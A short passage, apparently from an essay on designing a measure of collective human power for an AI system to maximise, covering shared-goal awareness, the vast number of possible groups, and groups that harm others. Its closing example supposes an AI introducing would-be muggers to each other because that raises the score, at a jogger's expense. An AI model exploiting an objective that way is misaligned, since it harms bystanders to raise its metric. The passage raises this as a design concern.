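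Anyone developing a measure of collective power would have to decide whether to assume that a group's members know they share a goal, since people who don't know may never try. They would also have to choose which groups to include, because 31 people can form more than two billion different groups. Some groups also use their power against other people. If two would-be muggers near the jogger's park met, their collective power would rise and hers would fall, so the score would have to give her loss enough weight to keep an AI system from introducing them.
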